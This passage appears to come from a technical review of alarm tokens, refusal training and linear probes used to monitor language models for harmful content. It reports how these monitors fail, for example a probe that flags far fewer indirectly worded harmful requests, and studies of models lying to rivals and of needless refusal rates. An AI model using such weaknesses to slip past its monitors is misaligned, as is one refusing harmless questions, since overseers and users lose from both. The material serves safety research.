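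a = (m − c) / ‖m − c‖

hazard(s) = cos(e(s), a)

where e(s) is the sentence's vector. The cosine is higher the more closely the sentence points towards the manipulation end. A score above 0.15 earns the sentence a special token directly before it, which happens to 40.5 percent of the sentences.

A trained chat model then continues pretraining on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 general documents. The training loss excludes the positions that hold the token, so the model never learns to emit it. A monitor therefore can't use the token's probability as a signal, as it can with the tag in Safety Pretraining.

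In the second stage, the model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions when the token comes before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. The training data also includes harmless questions and conversations. The company running the model never inserts the token for public users, so refusal is the default.

On Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on a public test of hazardous biology knowledge fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the four-option questions, so the lower score reflects refusals more than ignorance. In a separate test in chat format, the model scored 80.4 percent when the researchers supplied the token. When continued pretraining did not include the marks, the same fine-tuning left accuracy at 36.9 percent.

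Lee and colleagues checked for needless refusals using 166 harmless virology questions from a general exam. The Token Inoculation model refused 33 of them, or one in five. This was a large improvement over a comparison model trained on the same refusal examples but no hazardous answers, which refused 97. The original model refused none in the chat-format test.

To see where refusal begins, the researchers took the hidden state at layer 45 of 48 just before each answer, with the token absent. They reduced its 5,120 numbers to the two directions along which the questions varied most. The first direction ran almost exactly from the average virology question to the average hazardous one, but the two groups overlapped. The region that held 90 percent of the hazardous questions also held 43 percent of the virology questions. In the comparison model, refusals depended on a question's position along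 this direction, regardless of its group. The Token Inoculation model refused hazardous questions in the overlap at rates of up to 100 percent, but its refusal rate for virology questions at the same positions reached only about a third.

The model must have used some other information to tell these questions apart. It may have been information about harm, but a model could also use the subject named in each prompt or differences between the two groups, which come from different tests with different authors. The subject name can't be the full explanation, because the comparison model's prompts included it too and that model refused both groups. When the researchers removed the exam framing and asked for written answers, the model still refused 87.9 percent of the hazardous questions and 30.1 percent of the virology ones.

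Another analysis examines the token's hidden state more closely with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words that state already makes likely. Adding the token lowered the scores of "Sorry" and "Cannot" by about 5 points each and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. In the model whose continued pretraining data had no marks, the token still lowered "Cannot" by 4.2 but left "virus" almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates a switch for refusal and that the marked papers link it to a subject. The state they read was probably the token's own, since the token, when present, comes directly before the answer. But the change in "virus" shows a link to a topic, and only a probe of the token in both dangerous and harmless questions could show whether its state distinguishes them.

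Lee and colleagues also ran a randomised test of why the refusals had become more selective. They varied the share of the 2,000 hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30 to 100 percent, with five training runs at each of five levels. They defined selectivity as

1 − (refusal rate on virology questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

which is 0 if the model refuses both groups equally often and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous one. In the chat-format test, with refusal rates of 25.3 and 86.3 percent, it comes to about 0.71. Across the 24 runs that they kept, selectivity rose with accuracy on the hazardous questions when the token was present, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

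This supports the idea that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the material. But the link is moderate, and the researchers randomised the share of correct answers, not the knowledge each run ended up with. Wrong answers may also have disrupted training in other ways. In a smaller version with longer written answers, the correlation was 0.52 with the assigned share of correct answers and 0.68 with the resulting accuracy.

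The method also provides a counterexample to the claim that links learned late are brittle. The researchers trained a finished model for one more round to refuse hostile prompts. The model then answered almost no hazardous questions by default, but when given the token it still answered 43.6 percent correctly, about the same as the original model.

### Errors in the labels

In all these methods, software decides which text gets a warning. Minder and colleagues checked one such classifier, released by the Safety Pretraining group, on a different collection of web text. They had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 documents that the classifier had given the most severe score. The stronger model agreed on 2.7 percent of them and judged 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms included website registration records, pages full of piracy keywords, and chemical safety data sheets.

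A safety data sheet is full of words like "toxic" and "fatal", but its purpose is to prevent harm. If a classifier places warnings in such documents, a model that learns the warnings perfectly will have learned to react to alarming words rather than to harm. Maini and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms in order to miss as little unsafe text as possible. They combined a classifier of this type with a language model and used the higher of the two scores, so a score that was too high from either could put tags into harmless text. Minder and colleagues rechecked only documents that the classifier had flagged, so their audit could not find any dangerous text that the classifier had passed as safe because its language was bland.

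It's less clear how much these errors affect the finished models. Minder and colleagues found that the Safety Pretraining group's released model refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. The figure fell to 17.3 percent when they replaced the training that followed pretraining with their own, so much of the problem probably arose at that later stage. Maini and colleagues tested their method on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and found no increase in needless refusals. A more direct test would measure the tag's probability on documents where the classifier and a better judge disagree. A high probability on safety data sheets would show that the model had copied the classifier's mistake.

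The keyword lists in Token Inoculation bring surface cues into the labels. The sentence encoder reduces this problem, since a sentence can score highly without containing any of the keywords. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles the lists. In a paper that they reproduce, the token appears before a sentence about how the immune system controls the Epstein-Barr virus, knowledge that poses little danger. In a cyber security version of the method, the hazardous keywords include "printf" and "malloc", two functions that are common in ordinary programs.

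A larger training run may compensate for random labeling errors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and found that the method could tolerate noisy labels if the training run was large enough. Random errors tend to cancel out over many documents. But a classifier that flags every safety data sheet makes the same error each time, so a larger training run would give the model more opportunities to learn that error.

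## What the training losses ask for and what they leave open

Even with perfect labels, an alarm token can become tied to something other than harm, because training adjusts a model to make its loss small, and very different rules can make the loss equally small. The loss formulas also determine where in the model the harm labels have a direct effect, which matters when choosing a readout position.

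### The alarm probability as a linear readout

Let h be the final hidden state at some position, a the alarm token's row in the model's last matrix, and b the row for some ordinary word. Their scores are a · h and b · h. Softmax divides both by the same sum, which cancels when we compare the two probabilities:

log( p(alarm) / p(word) ) = (a − b) · h

This is the formula for a linear probe, with weights a − b and no offset. The alarm's log-odds against any one word are therefore a linear readout of the position before the alarm. The alarm's probability is not quite linear, because it also depends on the scores of all the other words:

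log( p / (1 − p) ) = a · h − log Σ exp(b_j · h)

where the sum runs over every token except the alarm. An operator who compared the alarm token with one fixed reference token would have a purely linear score, while Xhonneux and colleagues put their threshold on the probability itself.

Unlike fitting a probe, alarm training can also change h. When the target is the alarm token and the loss is −log p, the gradients are

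∂L/∂a = −(1 − p) h

∂L/∂h = −(1 − p)(a − b̄)

where b̄ is the average row of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the alarm's row towards the hidden state and the hidden state towards the alarm's row. (Some LoRA modules leave the last matrix unchanged, and then only the hidden states move.) A good alarm after training therefore doesn't show that the original model already held the information in this form.

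On harmless text, the Kullback-Leibler term penalises confident false alarms much more than faint ones. If the original model gave the unused token a probability of one in a billion and the new model gives it 0.5 at some harmless position, the penalty there is about 9.7. If the new model gives it 0.001 instead, the penalty is about 0.013, and the weight of 8 in the red flag loss raises that only to 0.1. But 0.001 is the threshold at which the monitor for *Llama* and *Phi* goes off, so the loss does little to prevent faint false alarms that this monitor would count.

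### What shapes the token's own hidden state

The harm labels train the model to predict the alarm token at the positions before it. No label directly trains the hidden state at the token's own position. Later positions can't influence earlier ones, so that state plays no part in predicting the token, and training can shape it only through the text that follows.

When the earlier text is visible, the red flag loss trains the model to ignore the token at later positions, because attending to it would likely move predictions away from the original model's. The first word after the token is an exception, because the model predicts it from the token's hidden state. That state has to collect whatever information the original model used at the preceding position to choose the next word. A probe might find signs of harm in it, but the loss only requires the state to hold information that helps with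 that one prediction.

Masking the earlier text removes that option, but this part of the loss applies only to harmful answers. Every training text that contains the token is harmful, so recording that a text is harmful would not help the model predict what follows. It does help to record what kind of harmful text it is, such as a recipe or a threatening letter. A probe could then separate harmful from harmless texts by topic, and it might fail on a topic absent from its training data. Developers could change this by also placing the token in harmless texts and masking the earlier text there. Recording whether a text is harmful would then help the model predict what comes next.

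The reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* has a clearer effect on later text, because a fresh, safe answer always follows it. Later positions need information that a reset occurred, but the token doesn't have to record what was wrong with the first attempt.

### When harm and a cue arrive together

If an alarming word appears in every harmful training text and in no harmless one, a rule that depends on the word has the same loss as the matching rule that depends on harm. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the two rules.

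Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all give the right answer in these pictures and in new ones made the same way. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

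The outcome is less obvious when cues are imperfect, as real ones usually are. In a hypothetical training set where half the examples are harmful, the presence or absence of an alarming word matches the label 95 percent of the time. The model also has a signal that tracks harm itself and is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the wording. The two make their mistakes independently. After deployment the signal is as accurate as before, but the word matches harm only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

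An alarm trained on both will weigh each by its reliability in training. The best log-odds are

± log(0.95 / 0.05) ± log(0.90 / 0.10) = ± 2.9 ± 2.2

with a plus wherever the word or the signal indicates harm. Whenever they disagree, the word outweighs the signal. The table compares this mixed alarm with alarms that use only one of the two, flagging a text when its probability exceeds one half.

| What the alarm reads | Training loss | Accuracy in training | AUC in training | Accuracy after the shift | AUC after the shift |
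|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 0.20 | 95% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.50 |
| The harm signal | 0.33 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.12 | 95% | 0.99 | 50% | 0.70 |

A developer who judged the alarms by training loss, or by a test set with the same mix of texts, would choose the mixed one. After the shift, its decisions are no better than chance, and the alarm that would have worked best is the one with the highest training loss of the three. The mixed alarm's AUC of 0.70 shows that its scores still contain some information about harm, but no single threshold gives it the 90 percent accuracy of the signal alone.

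The result depends on which source is more reliable in training. If the harm signal were right 99 percent of the time, its weight would rise to 4.6 and it would determine the alarm whenever the two sources disagreed. The mixed alarm would then be 99 percent accurate both before and after the shift. Developers can therefore improve the harm signal, or improve the data by adding harmful texts in bland language and harmless texts full of alarming words.

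### Why the easy rule often comes first

The calculation assumes that the model can use the word and the harm signal equally easily, but neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case where networks trained on artificial data could use either one simple feature or several complex ones. The networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced the AUC to 0.5, while the AUC stayed at 1.0 when all of the complex features were scrambled.

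This may be because the gradients shrink once a classifier has learned an easy cue. A simple classifier that starts with a probability of 0.5 for every text has an average error of 0.5, and this error drives learning. Once it has learned a cue that is right 95 percent of the time, the error is 0.05 on most texts and 0.95 on the few where the cue is wrong, for an average of 0.095. The training signal for learning anything harder has then dropped by about four fifths. With a perfect cue, it would fall towards zero.

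*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the shortcut is nearly perfect, accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where it is right and zero where it is wrong, even with enough data for the network to have learned the true rule without the shortcut. In the paper's simulations with a weaker shortcut, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

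More data can also tip the balance. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. Each rule has a fixed cost K, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a cost D for each example it predicts imperfectly. A learner should switch from a cue to a more accurate but more complex rule when the number of examples exceeds

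N = (K_rule − K_cue) / (D_cue − D_rule)

If a perfect rule for harm takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a word list, and the word list is right 95 percent of the time, the switch from the list to the rule comes at about 3,500 examples. If the list is right 99 percent of the time, the switch comes at about 12,400, and if the list is always right, it never comes. By this reasoning, the 32 answers that Xhonneux and colleagues generated for each harmful request may count as far fewer than 32 examples, since they share the request's subject and much of its vocabulary.

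Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With very large training sets, however, the networks began to use complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did but would not do so in other data. An alarm trained on millions of documents could similarly learn the house style of particular websites.

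It is less clear how much of this applies to a large language model. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on a great deal of text about harm, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn. The training algorithm also matters. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse plain stochastic gradient descent, but in an experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam, a popular alternative, learned more of the true feature and relied less on the simple one. Xhonneux and colleagues used a variant of Adam.

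There is still reason to expect language models to learn shortcuts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict text from particular phrases, templates or style, so a low loss may mean only that it has found the easiest of these. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, offers a different explanation, that networks favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple. Under either explanation, an alarm token might learn to respond to words like "bomb", which are both simple and frequent in harmful training text.

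### Harm features behind a faulty readout

A network that relies on a surface cue may still have learned the feature it was meant to learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

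A network trained on pictures in which the background matched the bird 95 percent of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. For a network trained on pictures in which the background always matched, the figure was 38.4 percent. The same two networks scored 93.7 and 94.0 percent when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so they had learned to recognise the birds but were giving too much weight to the backgrounds.

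The remedy is to replace only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small set in which every combination is equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. In the hypothetical alarm above, a balanced set would reduce the weight of the alarming word to log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, so the alarm would depend on the harm signal instead.

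The alarm token's row in the model's last matrix corresponds to that last layer. The same remedy here would be to fit a second probe to the hidden states from which the model predicts the token, using texts where wording and harm are unrelated.

Kirichenko and colleagues' closest test to this used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, where the misleading cue is any mention of a group such as Muslims or women. Retraining the last layer of a language model raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 percent, but the model still misjudged three in ten comments in its worst group. Average accuracy dropped from 92.1 to 87.2 percent.

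They also tested pictures with a simple digit above a harder image. Some networks scored zero on the worst group, although a new last layer could recover the harder feature well. Recovery failed when the digit matched the label perfectly and the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof fits this exception. A perfect cue can keep a much harder feature from developing at all, and a new last layer can't recover a feature the network never learned.

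Later studies have narrowed the claim in the title. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining could help on medical data but was still susceptible to misleading cues. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes seemed to work even without balanced data. They varied the balance directly and found that retraining helped mainly when the new data was better balanced than the old. So retraining an alarm's readout on more HarmBench and Alpaca examples would probably achieve little.

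The new readout can also learn its own cue. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that ordinary linear probes favour directions in which the hidden states vary most. Training usually penalises large weights. If a cue varies five times as much as the harm signal, it needs a weight only one fifth as large to have the same effect on the score, so the squared penalty is 25 times smaller.

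Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes this advantage. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which the misleading cues are words such as "no" and "never". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in their sense and may even be needed for the task. Alarming words pose a similar difficulty, because a harm detector can't just ignore the word "bomb".

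### When a named unit carries something else

Concept bottleneck models offer a second comparison. These networks first predict a set of named concepts, then compute an answer from those predictions alone. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network takes an X-ray as input, predicts features such as bone spurs, and computes the severity of arthritis from them. A doctor should be able to read the concept units and see why the network gave its answer.

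The units turned out to hold information beyond the concepts they are named after. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of an image influence each unit and found that the units did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traces part of the problem to units with continuous values, which can carry extra information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model uses the concept "young" to store the name of a basketball team, because the team helps it predict that the person is male.

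Researchers call this leakage. For a concept C, the unit's value Ĉ and the final answer Y, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells us about another. The unit leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. High accuracy on the concept doesn't rule this out, since *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things.

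The alarm token's loss likewise trains the model to give the token a high probability on harmful text, but nothing in the loss keeps information about topic, style or an upcoming refusal out of the hidden state. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that a leaking unit's value can't be interpreted as the probability that its concept is present. Similarly, an alarm probability of 0.3 need not mean a 30 percent chance that the text is harmful.

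In a concept bottleneck, all information has to pass through the named units, so training strongly pushes the network to store other information in them too. Language models normally have no such bottleneck, because later positions can attend to the earlier text directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one, and 0.002 for a model that predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, each from a single training run. The red flag model resembles the last of these when the earlier text is visible. Masking that text turns the token into a real bottleneck. This training option is meant to make the token's hidden state informative, but it is also the most likely to fill it with information about things other than harm.

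The comparison also fails because each concept unit has its own training label, whereas the alarm token's hidden state has none. Extra information in that hidden state isn't necessarily a defect, either. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when the named concepts leave out something the task needs, and "harmful" leaves out a lot. For example, an operator might want to know from the same hidden state whether the danger is a weapon or a fraud.

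*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted to alarm tokens. The test is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. If the model still predicts the answer well, information must be leaking through some other route. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a comparison model whose last layer reads continuous values leaked strongly. For an alarm token, the experimenter would train a second model with the token placed at random in harmful and harmless texts, then probe the token's hidden state in both models. If the probes did equally well, the state's information about harm would come from ordinary attention to the earlier text, and the alarm training would have added nothing.

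## What a probe result can and cannot show

A probe trained on the hidden state at an alarm token would show whether a simple classifier can use that state to separate harmful from harmless texts. Showing that the token represents harm would take much more evidence, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with harm.

### How a linear probe learns

The experimenter starts with texts labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They insert the alarm token into all of them, so that its presence gives nothing away, run the model on each text i, and save the hidden state h_i at the token's position in one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe turns each hidden state into a probability of harm,

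p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_i + b)))

and training adjusts w and b to minimise

− Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is the label. The sum is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability, and the last term penalises large weights. Apart from that penalty, each training step moves w in the direction Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i. Harmful texts with low scores pull w towards their hidden states, and harmless texts with high scores push it away.

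A high score on the training texts is very weak evidence that a probe has found a pattern. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts, with hidden states of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. When each hidden state contains more numbers than there are texts, some choice of w will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Only a test on new texts can show whether the probe has found a pattern. Experimenters also shouldn't use the test texts to choose the layer or threshold. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on separate validation data, of a different kind from the test data, and gave the most weight to false positives on harmless traffic unrelated to cyber security.

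### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a good score on new texts may come from the probe's ability to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

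| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the meaningless one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorization. On ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4).

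It isn't obvious how to apply control tasks to harm. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that they suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, so almost any real result looks selective. A more demanding control would give one random label to each topic or source, so that a probe could predict the labels only by recognising the topic or source. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects more broadly that Hewitt and Liang's control is a trivial memorising task that doesn't resemble natural language.

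*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that would be easier to apply to alarm tokens. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted, and hidden states from earlier positions work more often. To check that the probes did more than detect position, the researchers shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes did better than the new ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 in a *Llama* model and 0.263 in a *Qwen* model. Red flag training put most red flag tokens near the start of an answer, so a probe of that token would need a similar check.

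A probe for harm could have high selectivity even if it detected only words like "bomb", because it could still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, but for harm that inference is too strong.

### Why a failed probe proves little

When two labels agree on every training example, a probe may learn the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game built around this problem. A prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same.

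A probe trained to find the true bit in ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, in a *Gemma 2 9B* model that lied to rivals every time. One might conclude that the model had erased the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The first probe had in effect learned the prescribed answer. Since that answer is the opposite of the truth for rivals, its AUC for the prescribed answer was 1 − 0.006, or 0.994. (The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so it may have read a stored copy of the input.)

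Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary user. A probe trained in the usual way, on exam-style questions and casual chat, classified 94.5 percent of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in exam format, but none of the casually worded test prompts. For a probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, these figures were 7.2 and 100 percent. However, the prompts used to evaluate this second probe came from the same collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise those collections. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends a stricter design, in which every class has the same format, number of answer options and mix of vocabulary.

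These cases show that a probe can have low accuracy even when the hidden state contains the information. The probe may have learned a different label, and training it on better-balanced data may recover the information, as in last-layer retraining. Belinkov finds that early probing studies instead took low accuracy to mean the information was missing.

If a probe fails to predict harm from an alarm token, an experimenter can check the setup by training the same type of probe, at the same token, to predict the text's topic. If the new probe predicts the topic easily, the setup probably works, which makes the failure on harm more informative. Repeated failures on harm across several layers, types of probe and balanced datasets would make it more plausible that the information is absent, but would not prove it.

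### The comparisons an alarm token needs

Suppose a probe at an alarm token separates harmful from harmless texts very well. Several comparisons would help to explain the result.

| Compared with | If the probe at the alarm token does better | If both do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| The same token and position before alarm training | Alarm training made harm easier to read there | The original model already made it readable |
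| An untrained reserved token at the same position | The benefit is specific to the alarm token | Any added marker would work |
| The ordinary token just before it | The alarm token is a better readout position | The monitor could read the ordinary token |
| A word-count classifier on the raw text | The probe uses more than the text's vocabulary | Vocabulary may explain the result |
| A probe trained on labels shuffled within each topic and position | The probe separates texts that share a topic and position | Topic or position may explain the result |

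An experimenter comparing a model before and after alarm training should test the old probe on the new model as well as train a new one, because a difference could come from retraining the probe. Jayabahu gave a *Llama* model 14 system prompts. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfect on new ally conversations. Tsatsos ran both tests for ordinary fine-tuning, which rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees but changed the old probes' AUC on *XSTest* by at most 0.027.

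The untrained token is a necessary comparison because added text can help a probe even if it is unrelated to harm. David and Fomin (2026) found in *Prompted to Discriminate* that asking a model to sort a prompt into meaningless classes A and B improved a probe's ranking about as much as asking whether the prompt was malicious. The comparison also helps show where any benefit of alarm training lies. If the untrained token matches the alarm token and both beat the original model, training probably improved the hidden states throughout the text, and the untrained token gets that improvement through attention.

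In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same sources as the training data. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 percent accurate, so high accuracy on such data is very weak evidence that a probe does more than match vocabulary. *XSTest* is a better test because its alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. On it, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931.

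Matched pairs test the two hypotheses most directly. One set should change the harm and keep the wording almost the same, as *XSTest* does with killing a process and killing a person. The other should keep the harm and change the wording. If the probe detects harm, its score should change only in the first set, and if it detects alarming words, only in the second. If the scores change in both, the probe probably combines harm with surface cues. If they change in neither, it may be detecting something else, such as the topic.

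*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a test of the second kind, using 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. A linear probe, with its threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, flagged 43 percent of the indirect versions, 79 percent of the direct ones and 94 percent of the blunt ones. Human annotators confirmed that the intent was the same across versions, and most of the answers the model gave only to softer versions were harmful, which counts against the objection that vaguer requests are less harmful.

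The probe therefore responds strongly to wording. But it also flagged indirect requests far more often than ordinary prompts, so blunt wording can't explain all of its responses. The subject matter could still account for some of that difference. The probe's AUC was 0.91 on the indirect versions and 1.00 on the blunt ones, a much smaller change than in the flag rate, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden most of the probe's dependence on wording.

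### Information at a token and information concentrated there

Every position can attend to all the text before it, so a probe may be able to detect harm even at a full stop after a page of bomb-making instructions, although nobody trained the model to use full stops as alarms. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they use the last token's hidden state to represent an entire prompt.

A probe can have a high AUC at an alarm token and an equally high AUC at each of the next 40 tokens. To claim that harm information is concentrated at the alarm token, an experimenter has to show that the same kind of probe does worse at the tokens around it. The tokens just before it are the fairest comparison because they follow almost the same text, while later tokens may follow additional harmful sentences.

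Even a clear probe advantage at the alarm token would show only that harm is easier to read there. The token's hidden state can't contain information about harm that the preceding text lacks, so alarm training can only make that information more accessible. A probe can't show whether the model's later words depend on that hidden state, but hidden-state transplants can address that question.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

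In an ordinary test, the experimenter mixes several datasets and sets aside a random share of the examples for testing. In a leave-one-dataset-out test with datasets D₁ to D_K, the experimenter trains K probes, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each probe on the dataset left out of its training.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the ordinary test with the leave-one-dataset-out test on 18 collections of prompts, which included harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety training and hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. With *Llama 3.1 8B*, the AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Across four models, the AUC dropped by between 0.080 and 0.165.

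Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label those prompts by recognising which collection they came from. Recognising the collection was easy, since a separate classifier did it 96.6 percent of the time. But this shortcut can't fully explain the drop, which was still 12.5 points on collections with a real mixture of both classes.

The dataset left out to test a probe on an alarm token should be missing from both the alarm training and the probe's training. If a developer uses HarmBench for alarm training and leaves it out only when training the probe, the model's weights have already adapted to HarmBench's topics and phrasing. Testing on a left-out dataset also misses any cue that all the datasets share. If harmful requests contain alarming words in every dataset, a probe that relies on those words can pass each time, so this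 test doesn't replace matched pairs.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe finds only a correlation between hidden states and labels, so it takes a causal test to show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran such a test on BERT, an early model that predicts words from their context, by removing information from its hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the direction it relied on. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new hidden state is

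h′ = h − w (w · h) / ‖w‖²

They trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process until a new probe did little better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words and compared this with how well it did after they removed the same number of random directions.

A probe could find the beginnings of phrases in BERT's representations with 85.1 percent accuracy, against 59.3 percent for guessing the most common label. Removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. A probe could predict broad parts of speech with 92.3 percent accuracy, and removing them cut word accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent. Across the six properties tested, a small sample, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT's word accuracy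 depended on the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in the chat model Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the answer. Only about 12 percent of the top features ranked highly on both. Removing these shared features changed up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 percent for random features.

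Tests that remove information from a model can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between removing a property completely and leaving everything else intact. A model may therefore behave as before because some of the information survived, or behave very differently because the experimenter damaged something else. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase information about grammatical relations between words, and word accuracy fell to 7.1 percent. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3 percent, so most of the damage could have come from the number of directions removed.

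An experiment could remove the directions that predict harm from an alarm token's hidden state and check whether the model's next words change. If they don't, the experiment would give no evidence that the model uses the information there, though a monitor could still read it from the original state.

### From a probe score to useful flags

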